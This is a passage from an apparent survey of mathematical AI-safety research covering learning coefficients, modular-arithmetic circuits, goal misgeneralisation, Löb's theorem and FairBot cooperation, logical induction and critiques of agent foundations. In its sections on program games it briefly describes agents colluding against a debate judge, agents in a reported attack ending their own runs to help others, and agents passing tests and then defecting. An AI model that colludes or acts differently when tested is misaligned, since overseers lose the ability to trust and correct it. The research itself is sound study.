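The same formula applies to separate regions of parameter space, so we can use it to work out which solutions the Bayesian learner gives more probability. If two regions both contain perfect fits, with coefficients 10 and 12 and equal multiplicities, the first receives about $n^2$ times as much probability, up to a constant. With a thousand examples, that is a factor of a million. A simpler region can receive more probability even when its fit is slightly worse. If its coefficient is lower by 5 but its loss is higher by 0.01 per example, it has the advantage as long as $0.01n < 5\log n$, which holds up to about 4,200 examples. Beyond that,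 the more complex region receives more probability.

### Gradient descent takes a single path

Companies train networks by gradient descent, which moves one set of weights downhill from a random start and doesn't compare volumes. Noise from using small batches of data makes training resemble Bayesian sampling in some settings, but no general theorem shows that gradient descent tends to find solutions with small $\lambda$.

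MAIS-07 proposes starting with deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row. The simplest case multiplies two numbers whose product $a$ should equal a target $s$. If both numbers start out equal and small, then under gradient descent in continuous time

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a),$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed. The product stays near zero for a while, rises quickly, then levels off at $s$. Starting from $a = 0.001$, it takes $3.5\tau$ to get halfway to a target of 1 and $6.2\tau$ to get halfway to a target of 0.5. A larger network learns many such targets at once, strongest first. If their times are far enough apart, the training loss falls in a staircase of flat stretches and sudden drops.

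Levine conjectures that as the loss falls in steps, the learning coefficient rises in matching steps. But the loss plateaus near saddle points, where some directions lead to lower loss, so the volume of parameters that do at least as well doesn't shrink to zero and the usual definition of the coefficient doesn't apply. The first task is therefore to find the right definition, and the second is to prove the conjecture or find a counterexample.

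### Measuring the coefficient in a language model

Algebraic geometers can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for some simple models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial in two variables. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only bounds, for certain solutions of small networks. For larger networks, researchers estimate a local version of $\lambda$ around the trained weights. They run gradient descent from those weights, with added noise and a pull back towards the starting point, and measure how far the loss rises on average.

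In small transformers, the type of network behind language models, these estimates jump or change direction when the network learns something new. Researchers have since applied this method and related ones to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' outputs. Until recently, nobody had compared the estimates in a pretrained language model with a mechanism identified by another method.

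Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 public snapshots of its training. By switching off parts of the model, they identified 26 of its 144 components as a circuit for closing nested brackets. They then measured how tightly the data constrained each component's weights, and whether this changed when the component's effect on the predictions changed.

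It did, with a median correlation of 0.51 between successive snapshots for a measure based on the loss's curvature. Much of this was a trend across the whole model, since the correlation was still 0.50 when each component's curvature was compared with the median effect of all components. In the finished model, the estimated coefficients ranked components in roughly the same order as their effects, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

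Ji and colleagues also found that the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained solution. When they kept the weights close enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly everything, and the correction from higher-order terms was typically 0.03%. The estimate also kept growing at finer scales and didn't settle on a single value.

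This is consistent with Watanabe's theorem, which describes a limit, but it raises the question of what the estimates for billion-parameter models have been measuring. At least in this model, simpler curvature measures captured most of the useful information.

### Circuits that representation theory explains

Theory and experiment agree much better on small algebraic tasks. Take addition modulo a prime $p$, which uses remainders as RSA does. Researchers who reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained on this task found that it uses Fourier analysis. It turns each number $a$ into an angle $2\pi ka/p$ for some whole number $k$, adds the angles, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

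$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

The correct answer scores 1, and every other answer scores lower. With $p = 53$, the next-highest score is 0.993, so a network can separate the answers more clearly by combining several values of $k$.

A network whose neurons square their inputs can do this calculation too. If a neuron receives $\cos A + \cos B$, its output contains the product $2\cos A\cos B$, which equals $\cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B)$. The $\cos(A+B)$ term encodes the required sum, and other neurons can cancel the rest.

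Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended this to groups, where elements combine by a multiplication table and the order may matter. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each element so that $\rho(gh) = \rho(g)\rho(h)$, and every representation of a finite group is built from a few irreducible ones. To multiply $a$ and $b$, a network can score each answer $c$ by the trace, or diagonal sum, of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$. For example, the group of six rearrangements of three objects has irreducible representations of sizes 1, 1 and 2. With the representation of size 2, the correct answer scores 2 and the others score 0 or −1.

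A trained network uses only some of the irreducible representations, and which ones it uses varies with its random initial weights. The problem in MAIS-05 is to find the probability of each outcome for a network with one hidden layer, as a function of its width and the penalty on large weights. Nobody can yet predict these probabilities, although the possible outcomes come from a short, known list.

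The same tasks also test singular learning theory. Networks learning modular addition often memorise the training examples first, then much later, and quite suddenly, start getting new ones right. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a move from a memorising solution to a general one with a smaller $\lambda$. For $p = 53$, averaged over 100 random starts, their estimate of $\lambda$ rose to a peak and then declined as the network began to generalise, even though they calculated it from the training examples alone.

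Cullen and colleagues' formulas support the explanation less well than their experiment does. For a network of the size they trained, with 1,024 hidden neurons, the formulas give a coefficient of at most 27,136 for memorising and 80,896 for generalising, but the explanation requires generalising to have the lower coefficient. The first figure is calculated with the first layer's weights frozen, so the two aren't really comparable. A solution that effectively uses fewer neurons would also have a lower coefficient than the second formula gives. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that fully linking the Bayesian theory to gradient descent remains an open problem.

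MAIS-06 is the question of whether a small $\lambda$ goes with a readable mechanism, leaving gradient descent aside. Specifically, the problem is to determine whether, among all networks of squaring neurons that add perfectly modulo $p$, those with the smallest $\lambda$ always use a single value of $k$ in each active neuron. The first interesting case, with $p = 5$ and nine neurons, is small enough to study with computer algebra. A counterexample would show that a solution can be simple in the theory's sense and still be hard for people to read.

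### The agent that learned to move right

In all these tasks, the training examples and the new ones come from the same source. But alignment also concerns how systems behave in situations their developers didn't foresee. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but ran to the right-hand end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities under new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended.

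MAIS-08 reduces the game to one dimension, where the agent can only move left or right. "Move right" and "go to the coin" both work perfectly on the training data, and the problem is to predict which one the agent learns.

For a linear policy, the answer depends on how the input encodes the coin's position. Suppose the agent sees the number 1 together with a signal that is $c$ when the coin is on the right and $-c$ when it is on the left. It moves right if a weighted sum of the two is positive. In training, every input is $(1, c)$ and the correct move is always right, so gradient descent keeps pushing the weights in the direction $(1, c)$. After long enough training they are nearly proportional to it, wherever they started. When the coin is on the left, the weighted sum is then proportional to

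$$1\cdot 1 + c\cdot(-c) = 1 - c^2.$$

The agent goes to the coin if $c = 2$ and walks away from it if $c = \tfrac12$. The developer may have chosen $c$ as a unit of measurement without thinking about it, and no test with the coin on the right could distinguish the two values.

The open problem replaces the linear policy with a two-layer network and places the coin at random in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of training episodes. The task is to find the probability, over random starts, that the trained network follows the "move right" rule when the two rules disagree. Nobody has solved this for any $\varepsilon$, including zero, even for a network with two hidden neurons. Developers want to know whether a language model has learned to be helpful or only to look helpful to its graders, which is the same kind of question about a much larger system.

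### Will toy theorems reach large models?

There is a good case for pessimism about predicting what a network learns. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, says that understanding lags far behind engineering because the models are so large and because some of their behaviour doesn't appear in smaller ones. It cites the 33 years between the universal approximation theorem and ChatGPT as an example of theory leading to practice. That theorem states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, but it leaves open the more important question of which function training will find.

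UK AISI's research agenda, *Learning Theory*, acknowledges a large gap between real training and theoretical models of it. It asks researchers to catalogue the ordinary engineering choices that theory ignores, such as batch sizes and learning-rate schedules, and find out which matter. It also asks for the simplest toy settings in which failure under new conditions is the most likely outcome. The hope is that developers could eventually predict a harmful tendency and change the training before paying for the run.

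Toy results can already serve as warnings. If a method can't recover 256 known features, we can't assume it recovers millions of unknown ones. The linear coin agent shows that a seemingly harmless choice of units can determine a system's goal. Reassuring results are harder to generalise, since even within Pythia-1B, theory and mechanism largely stopped agreeing when the text changed.

### Choosing among the open problems

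The answers to the five questions differ across parts of this work. The learning coefficient has an accepted definition that doesn't depend on how one labels the parameters, but "feature" has no such definition. MAIS-03 avoids this difficulty by assuming that true directions exist. Researchers can check a recovery theorem on synthetic data, where they chose the dictionary themselves, but not on a language model.

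Watanabe's theorem requires a model that can represent the truth exactly, which no language model does for human writing. The coefficient is also sensitive to tiny errors. If we change $a^2b^2$ to

$$a^2b^2 + 10^{-9}(a^2+b^2),$$

the cross of perfect solutions shrinks to a point and $\lambda$ jumps from 1/2 to 1. A learner with a million examples would hardly notice the change. A version of the theory for a fixed amount of data, where such a small change had a small effect, would be much easier to apply to real networks.

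None of these results yet changes how a company trains a model, although developers can already use the refusal direction to alter one. MAIS-05 and MAIS-06 have the cleanest statements, so AI may well solve them soon, but a solution would mostly concern networks that do algebra. MAIS-08 is closer to a decision developers face. Even a partial answer could show whether a few unusual training examples are enough to rule out the wrong goal, or whether developers also need to change how the network receives its input.

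## Agent foundations: self-reference, logical uncertainty and the dispute over their use

Agent foundations starts from ideal reasoners that nobody could build, rather than from the trained networks that theories of learning describe. Researchers study what it would mean for these reasoners to trust a successor, estimate what they can't yet prove, or cooperate. Much of this work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name. The work produced some surprising theorems, and people have argued for a decade about whether those theorems help with alignment.

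### Why MIRI turned to mathematics

In the early 2010s nobody knew what kind of program a very capable AI would be. MIRI's researchers thought it might rewrite itself many times, and that tests would offer little protection if the system was clever enough to recognize them. They wanted to know what a correct solution would look like, even with unlimited computing power.

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein compared alignment to chess in MIRI's 2014 technical agenda. MIRI thought alignment had no equivalent of the perfect chess program that Claude Shannon described in 1950. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that no machine could really play chess. Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly, given an impractical amount of time, by following every line of play to its end. A practical machine took another 47 years to beat the world champion, but its engineers knew what they were approximating.

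The nearest thing was AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses leave out any world that contains AIXI or another agent like it. It also reasons as if it were outside the world, but a real AI runs on hardware it could damage or modify. MIRI wanted a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. It also worked on how to specify goals and on corrigibility.

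### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Because a proof can be coded as a number, PA can express the claim "$\varphi$ has a proof in PA", written $\Box\varphi$. One would expect PA to prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, meaning "if $\varphi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$ is true". In 1955 Martin Löb showed that it does so only for statements it can already prove:

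$$\text{if } PA \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } PA \vdash \varphi.$$

The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself. By a method of Kurt Gödel's, we can write a $\psi$ that PA proves equivalent to "if $\psi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$", or $\Box\psi \to \varphi$. Now suppose PA proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, and reason inside PA:

1. If $\psi$ has a proof, then so does the equivalent sentence $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.
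2. If $\psi$ has a proof, then PA can check that proof, so $\Box\psi$ has a proof too.
3. Joining these two proofs gives a proof of $\varphi$. So $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$, and by our assumption $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.

The last formula is equivalent to $\psi$, so PA has just proved $\psi$. It can therefore prove $\Box\psi$ as well, and $\varphi$ follows.

If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", then $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ means that PA is consistent. This gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

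### Trusting a successor

Imagine an agent that acts only after proving that the action is safe. It wants to replace itself with a faster version that follows the same rule. To justify this, it has to prove that whatever its successor proves safe really is safe. Both use the same proof system, so for each action the agent needs

$$\Box(\text{the action is safe}) \to \text{the action is safe}.$$

The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* explain that, by Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It would then have to do all the reasoning it was meant to delegate. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

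One partial solution is to use a weaker successor. An agent that uses PA plus an axiom that PA's theorems are true can trust a successor that uses plain PA. But the successor lacks the extra axiom, so it can't trust a copy of itself. An agent that starts with 100 such axioms, each stating that the theorems of the previous system are true, runs out after 100 replacements.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post introducing the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that the point of studying proofs was to address an independent risk of failure at each self-modification, not to feel absolutely safe. If each of 1,000 modifications has a 1% chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the chance that the goals survive them all is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. He conceded that first-order logic, which the paper uses, fits few real environments outside a computer chip, and that nobody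 had a good version of the approach for agents with probabilistic beliefs or limited computing time.

*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* treats the obstacle as less serious, since people use formal reasoning every day without first proving that it is sound. On this reading, Löb's theorem is only a reminder that an agent can't establish its own soundness by logic alone. That seems right, and developers don't demand such a proof before they replace one model with the next. But they then have to rely on other evidence, mostly tests, and MIRI turned to proofs because it doubted that tests would be enough.

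### Two programs that cooperate

Löb's theorem can also help agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet once will both defect and get nothing.

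The game changes if the players are programs that read each other's source code before they choose. If a program is written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, two copies would get 2 points each, but the program would defect against a copy with one extra space in its code.

Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and four colleagues described a better program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot cooperates if it can prove in PA that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

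Let $A$ mean that the first FairBot cooperates and $B$ that the second does. From the programs' code, PA can prove $\Box B \to A$ and $\Box A \to B$. If "$A$ and $B$" had a proof, then $A$ and $B$ would each have one, so both programs would cooperate. PA therefore proves

$$\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B),$$

and by Löb's theorem it proves $A \wedge B$. Both searches succeed. The argument never uses the fact that the two programs are identical, so it also works if they are written in different programming languages, or even if they use different proof systems.

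FairBot can't be exploited as long as PA proves only true statements about the programs, because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent will too. But it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it would score 3 by defecting. The same paper describes PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against programs that always cooperate, but still cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

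### The gap in the bounded theorem

FairBot may have to search forever, so no real program can implement it. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, addressed this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). His version of FairBot searches only proofs of length at most $k$. To show that two copies cooperate, he needed a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of length. Write $\Box_k\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ has a proof of length at most $k$", and let $\varphi[k]$ be a statement that depends on $k$. Roughly, if the proof system can prove

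$$\Box_k\,\varphi[k] \to \varphi[k] \quad\text{for all large } k,$$

then $\varphi[k]$ really does have a proof of length at most $k$, once $k$ passes some threshold.

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, was an early critic who doubted that this applied to real programs. He noted that PA's axioms also hold in "non-standard" number systems, which contain numbers larger than every ordinary one. If the threshold were such a number, no real search would reach it. This objection seems mistaken, because the theorem is about ordinary proofs, which are finite strings of symbols, so its threshold is an ordinary number.

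Critch's theorem was published in a logic journal in 2019. In July 2026, during Levine's audit of AI-generated open problems, GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July. Levine's problem list now includes the task of establishing a condition called internal domination for specific proof systems. This presumably means that the allowed proof length must grow fast enough and that the system itself must be able to prove this.

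In November, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) published *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, which gives a Lean proof of a bounded Löb theorem, and of cooperation between two bounded FairBots, for one specific system based on PA. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. More than half of the lines prove a weaker form of Critch's assumption about how long a proof the system needs to verify one of its own proofs. Critch assumed that this length is proportional to the length of the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved only that it is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the original length. This is enough because the argument only requires verifying proofs that are tiny compared with $k$.

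They also settled a match that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had listed as an open problem in 2022. The match is between the bounded FairBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof in the system into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and its opponent cooperates.

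Other matches are still open. Sometimes a program can cooperate only if it proves that its opponent's search will fail. If a fixed search fails, its failure can be proved, but the proof may be longer than the program's own limit. Nobody knows how long such proofs have to be, and 9 of the 78 pairings that Duclaux and colleagues studied depend on this length.

### Probabilities for mathematical facts

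FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't, while most reasoning about mathematics is less clear-cut. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth decimal digit of $\pi$ might reasonably give a 10% chance that it is 7. But standard probability theory gives every theorem probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0, so it describes only a reasoner who has already worked out all the consequences of the axioms.

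In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor proposed logical induction as a definition of good reasoning under this kind of uncertainty. A logical inductor sets a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 for each sentence $\varphi$ on each day $n$, while a slow process keeps proving theorems. A share in $\varphi$ is worth 1 if $\varphi$ is true and 0 if it is false. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

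Many good properties follow from this one condition. Every price has to settle down, because if one kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 0.4 and sell it at 0.6, gaining 0.2 each time and never risking more than 0.4. If a fast program lists true statements that each take years to prove, the inductor must learn to price them near 1 long before anyone proves them. If their prices stayed below 0.9, a trader could keep buying them and collect when the proofs arrived. If no fast method can predict certain digits of $\pi$ better than chance, the inductor learns to give each possible digit a price near 0.1.

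A logical inductor also learns to trust its own future prices. If it learns only that it will later price a claim above 70%, it should price the claim at about 70% or more now. This partly avoids the Löbian obstacle, because the inductor trusts its later reasoning without a proof of that reasoning's soundness.

"Logical Induction" gives an algorithm that meets the definition, but nobody could use it for anything substantial. It simulates a growing list of traders with limited budgets and looks for prices at which their combined trades make almost no money. Such prices exist by a fixed-point theorem, and the algorithm finds them by brute force. With 100 sentences and 100 possible prices for each, there are $10^{200}$ combinations. The algorithm's guarantees also hold only in the long run, so a logical inductor could set absurd prices for the first billion days.

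Bayesian inference assumes unlimited computing power, and logical induction assumes a finite but growing amount. In *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016), Critch called for a more realistic theory that would cover a reasoner with exactly 1 GB of memory and a 1 GHz processor and still allow people to prove how well it performs. He argued that a method that works but is hard to analyse does little for safety, because people can learn its behaviour only by testing it.

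### What would have happened otherwise

To choose between actions, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took each one. This is hard to define for a program, because its code already fixes its output. Critch gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which a game searches for a proof that the agent will answer "1" and puts a million points in a pot if it finds one. The agent gets the pot if it answers "1", and the pot plus another 1,000 points if it answers "2". An agent that treats the pot as fixed answers "2" and gets only 1,000 points, while one that treats the pot as something it controls answers "1" and gets a million. Critch wanted a general rule for what an agent should regard as under its control.

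An agent can get even a trivial choice wrong by following a rule that sounds sensible. Suppose an agent is offered either $5 or $10, and takes the $10 unless it can prove that it would get nothing by doing so. If the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" had a proof, the agent would take the $5, and the statement would be true because its first half was false. The agent's proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

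The logic here is correct, but the mistake is to read "if" in the logical sense, which makes any statement of the form "if the agent takes this action, then X" true when the agent doesn't take the action. The agent needs an account of what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. Researchers call such conditionals counterlogicals, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of them.

### Worlds outside the agent's hypotheses

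A Bayesian learner does well if the truth is among its hypotheses. For an agent in the real world it almost never is, because the world is larger than the agent and contains other agents as complicated as itself. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 70%. In fact the coin is fair. After 10,000 tosses, a typical gap between heads and tails is about 100. With 100 more heads than tails, the learner favours the 70% hypothesis by

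$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{100} \approx 10^{37} \text{ to } 1.$$

It is practically certain of something false and would pay almost 70 cents for a bet that is worth 50.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing an alternative, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. A hypothesis in their theory is a set $K$ of probability distributions, which can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent picks the policy $\pi$ with the best worst case:

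$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu \in K}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U],$$

where $U$ is its utility. For the coin, $K$ could contain every probability of heads from 30% to 70%. A bet that pays a dollar on heads is then worth at least 30 cents, so the agent buys it for 20 cents but refuses it at 40. Refusing is a mistake if the coin is fair, which is the cost of this kind of caution.

An agent can also learn which of several such sets describes its world. The aim is to bound its regret, which is how much less it earns than the best policy for the correct set would have guaranteed. In 2024 Kosoy proved such a bound for an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options, where each option has an unknown set of outcome distributions and an adversary picks one from the set. Such theorems need an assumption that rules out irreversible early mistakes, because an agent can't learn from a mistake that destroys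 it.

### The case against agent foundations

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, asked outside and internal reviewers to assess several of MIRI's papers. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research the funder might support. It likened the reviewed work to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It still gave MIRI $500,000, and the following year it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine-learning researcher it respected had been very impressed by MIRI's work on logical induction.

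In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, questioned whether this research was useful. He argued that developers would probably build advanced AI with machine learning, and said he couldn't see how a theory of ideal reasoning would apply to it. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways people would approve of. He also noted that few safety researchers outside MIRI found its case for the research convincing.

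From 2017, MIRI shifted much of its effort to new, mostly unpublished research, and in 2020 it reported that this had largely failed. In 2024 it prioritised policy and public communication, and its agent foundations team left to continue independently. Yudkowsky now thinks that AI is advancing too fast for this team's kind of research to matter much. He hasn't retracted any theorems, and his judgement depends on this forecast, which other people can reject.

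Another criticism is that the remaining problems are badly chosen. Some, such as counterlogicals, are ill-defined, because nobody can list the properties that a solution should have. Others are precise but far too general. Arbitrary programs have so little in common that one can seldom prove much about all of them. Henry Rice showed in 1953 that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Mathematicians usually get further by finding a smaller class of objects with more structure, but here the smaller class may contain no real AI.

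### Replies, including a philosophical one

MIRI's main reply has been that people need clear concepts before they can design good methods. Shannon's chess program was useless in practice, but his successors needed it. Goldwasser and Micali's definition of secrecy played a similar role in cryptography. But Shannon could say exactly what his program would do given enough time. After more than a decade, agent foundations has similarly exact definitions for some parts of reasoning, but not for an aligned agent.

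David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk and policy, argued in 2023 that foundational work also helps with current techniques, since experimenters often study problems that theorists identified years earlier. For example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, some of them connected with MIRI, described deceptive alignment in 2019, and laboratories now test for it. But their paper contains hardly any mathematics, so the example is better evidence for thinking carefully about hypothetical agents than for proving theorems about them. Manheim added that regulation might slow AI down enough for theory to catch up. He also argued that foundational work would take little away from research on the safety of language models, because that research was no longer badly short of money and not everyone suited to the mathematics was equally suited to machine learning. He thought the work was unlikely to speed up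 AI development, but some sympathetic readers were less sure, because a better theory of planning could also help people build better planners.

Kosoy answers the complaint about tractability with her learning-theoretic research agenda, first published in 2018. It tries to express questions about agents in terms of regret bounds and computational complexity, which gives researchers something definite to prove. Mayer's answer to her question about compressing words shows that AI systems can now help. The agenda may also become more valuable as AI takes over research, because somebody has to decide what thousands of automated researchers should work on. It is still far from practical use. Researchers can't draw conclusions about a language model from a regret bound for an ideal learner unless someone shows that the model learns in a similar way.

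Some people who spent years on these problems used to say that alignment looks like a programming problem but is really a mathematical one. They now think it is a philosophical one, about what minds and goals are, and they doubt that anyone can state its important parts as well-posed questions for mathematicians. If they are right, AI systems that prove theorems won't help much either. Their view is hard to test because they say the essential problem is hard to state. But a question that looks philosophical can become mathematical, as the meaning of secrecy did after somebody proposed a definition.

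### Can today's AI agents play program games?

AI agents already negotiate, buy things and write code for one another. Levine considers program games a natural model of how they interact, because programs can be transparent to each other in ways that people can't. This is probably the most direct claim that any of these theorems applies to current systems.

To use FairBot's strategy, an agent would have to read its opponent's code, know that this code is what runs, and prove something about it. Companies usually keep their models' weights secret. Even with the weights, nobody can prove that a large language model will cooperate in a given negotiation. The bounded FairBot isn't practical even against simple opponents. Duclaux and colleagues say that its search is finite but takes too much computation, so they prove what their programs would do instead of running them. They also haven't calculated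 how large $k$ must be before two copies cooperate.

It is easier for an agent to run a copy of its opponent and respond to what the copy does. If the opponent does the same, the simulations could go on forever, so each program cooperates outright with some small probability. If that probability is 5%, the chain stops after 20 programs on average. Two agents could also each write a short program, let it make one decision and publish the code. Other software could verify a program that small, but an ordinary escrow service would often serve the same purpose without Löb's theorem.

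Partial information may matter more in practice. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight simple programs only a probabilistic signal about which opponent they faced, and varied how much it revealed. In one setting, the programs had to be 80% confident in an opponent before they cooperated. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, mutual defection was the only stable outcome. At 48%, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. The exact threshold depends on the choice of programs and on an unsettled convention for the matches, so it isn't a prediction about language models.

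They also proved, more generally, that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, then reading the available information makes no difference, and the stable outcomes are those of the original game. The result applies to agents that know each other only through tests. If an agent can tell a test from a real negotiation, it can pass the test and then defect.

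Cooperation between AI systems isn't always good for people. Two AI debaters that are supposed to expose each other's mistakes could instead cooperate by colluding against the judge, so a developer might want to keep them from learning much about each other. But agents can also collude without any proofs. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, though they gained nothing themselves. Program games can show that transparency makes collusion possible, but explaining this incident would probably require knowing how the agents were trained and what they were told.

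### What a mathematician could take on

The trader criterion does well on the first of the five questions. Like Goldwasser and Micali's game, it covers every efficient adversary. A critic could refute a proposed reasoner by describing a trader that beats it. There is no comparable definition of a counterlogical or an agent.

Most of the results match real systems poorly. FairBot's theorem is about programs that search for proofs, and logical induction is about an algorithm that nobody can run at a useful scale. Their assumptions are easy to check for a program written to fit them but not for a trained network. Small errors can also make the results fail. A FairBot whose search limit is slightly too low finds no proof and defects, and an asymptotic guarantee allows any behaviour over a finite period. Infra-Bayesianism handles errors better, because its hypotheses don't have to describe the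 whole world. None of these theorems has yet changed how a company trains a model, although the work on transparency could influence how developers set up debates between models.

The best problems for a newcomer make the existing theorems quantitative. In MAIS-01, from Levine's list, the task is to determine how long the shortest proof of $\varphi$ can be when $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ has a proof $k$ symbols long. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would show how much proof search two FairBots need in order to cooperate. Levine suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and using a computer to find the smallest $k$ that works. AI may well solve this problem soon, since it is already stated precisely. A version of logical induction with useful guarantees on fixed hardware would be much more valuable, but someone first has to decide what those guarantees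 should be.

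## Goals, human preferences and shutdown: where the definition is the hard part

Most theorems in agent foundations take an agent's goal as given, but developers of a trained model have to guess its goal from what it does. They also have to choose a goal to train it towards, and be able to stop it if they chose badly. Mathematicians have proved theorems about all three problems, often with short proofs, but it has been harder to decide what "goal", "preference" and "accepting correction" should mean.

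### Reading an agent's beliefs from its choices

Suppose a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Treatment A cures 90% of patients who carry a certain gene and 20% of those who don't, while treatment B cures 40% and 80%. The AI is told the share $p$ of patients who carry the gene, but not which patients do. A then cures a fraction $0.2 + 0.7p$ of patients and B cures $0.8 - 0.4p$. These are equal when $1.1p = 0.6$, so an AI that maximizes the number of patients cured chooses B when $p$ is below about 0.545 and A when it is above.

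An observer who doesn't know the cure rates can learn about them by varying $p$ and watching for the switch. The value 0.545 tells her that B's advantage among non-carriers is 1.2 times A's advantage among carriers. To get the rates themselves, she needs to interfere more. In a fraction $q$ of cases, she supplies a carrier and makes B fail. In the rest, she makes A fail and B work. If A cures a fraction $a$ of carriers, the AI switches when $qa = 1-q$. She sees this happen at $q \approx 0.526$, and so

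$$a = \frac{1-q}{q} \approx 0.9.$$

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turned this trick into a general theorem. A world model describes how actions change the world. Here it is a diagram showing which variables affect which, together with the probabilities. Suppose an agent makes the best possible decision whenever someone forces a variable to a new value, changes it by a fixed rule, or mixes such interventions at random. Then its decisions determine the diagram for every variable that affects its score, including hidden ones. If its decisions fall short of the best by at most $\delta$, the observer can still recover an approximate model. For small $\delta$ the error grows in proportion to $\delta$, though she may miss some weak causal links.

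Levine contrasts such an agent with a thermostat. A thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater will keep chilling a room that is already too cold. The thermostat works only while its surroundings stay the same, so its behaviour doesn't reveal a model of them.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The observer must know what the agent is trying to achieve, and the agent must know which intervention has been made and cope with every possible one. The agent's decision also can't change the environment, which rules out most robots and coding agents. *General agents contain world models* (2025) covers agents that do change their environment, provided they can handle a wide range of goals with many steps. According to Levine, the error in each recovered probability shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for goals that chain $n$ steps together, even if the agent usually fails at them. Neither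 theorem shows that the network stores its model in a form people could find. An agent that copes only with familiar situations may have no complete model to recover.

### The same behaviour with the opposite goal

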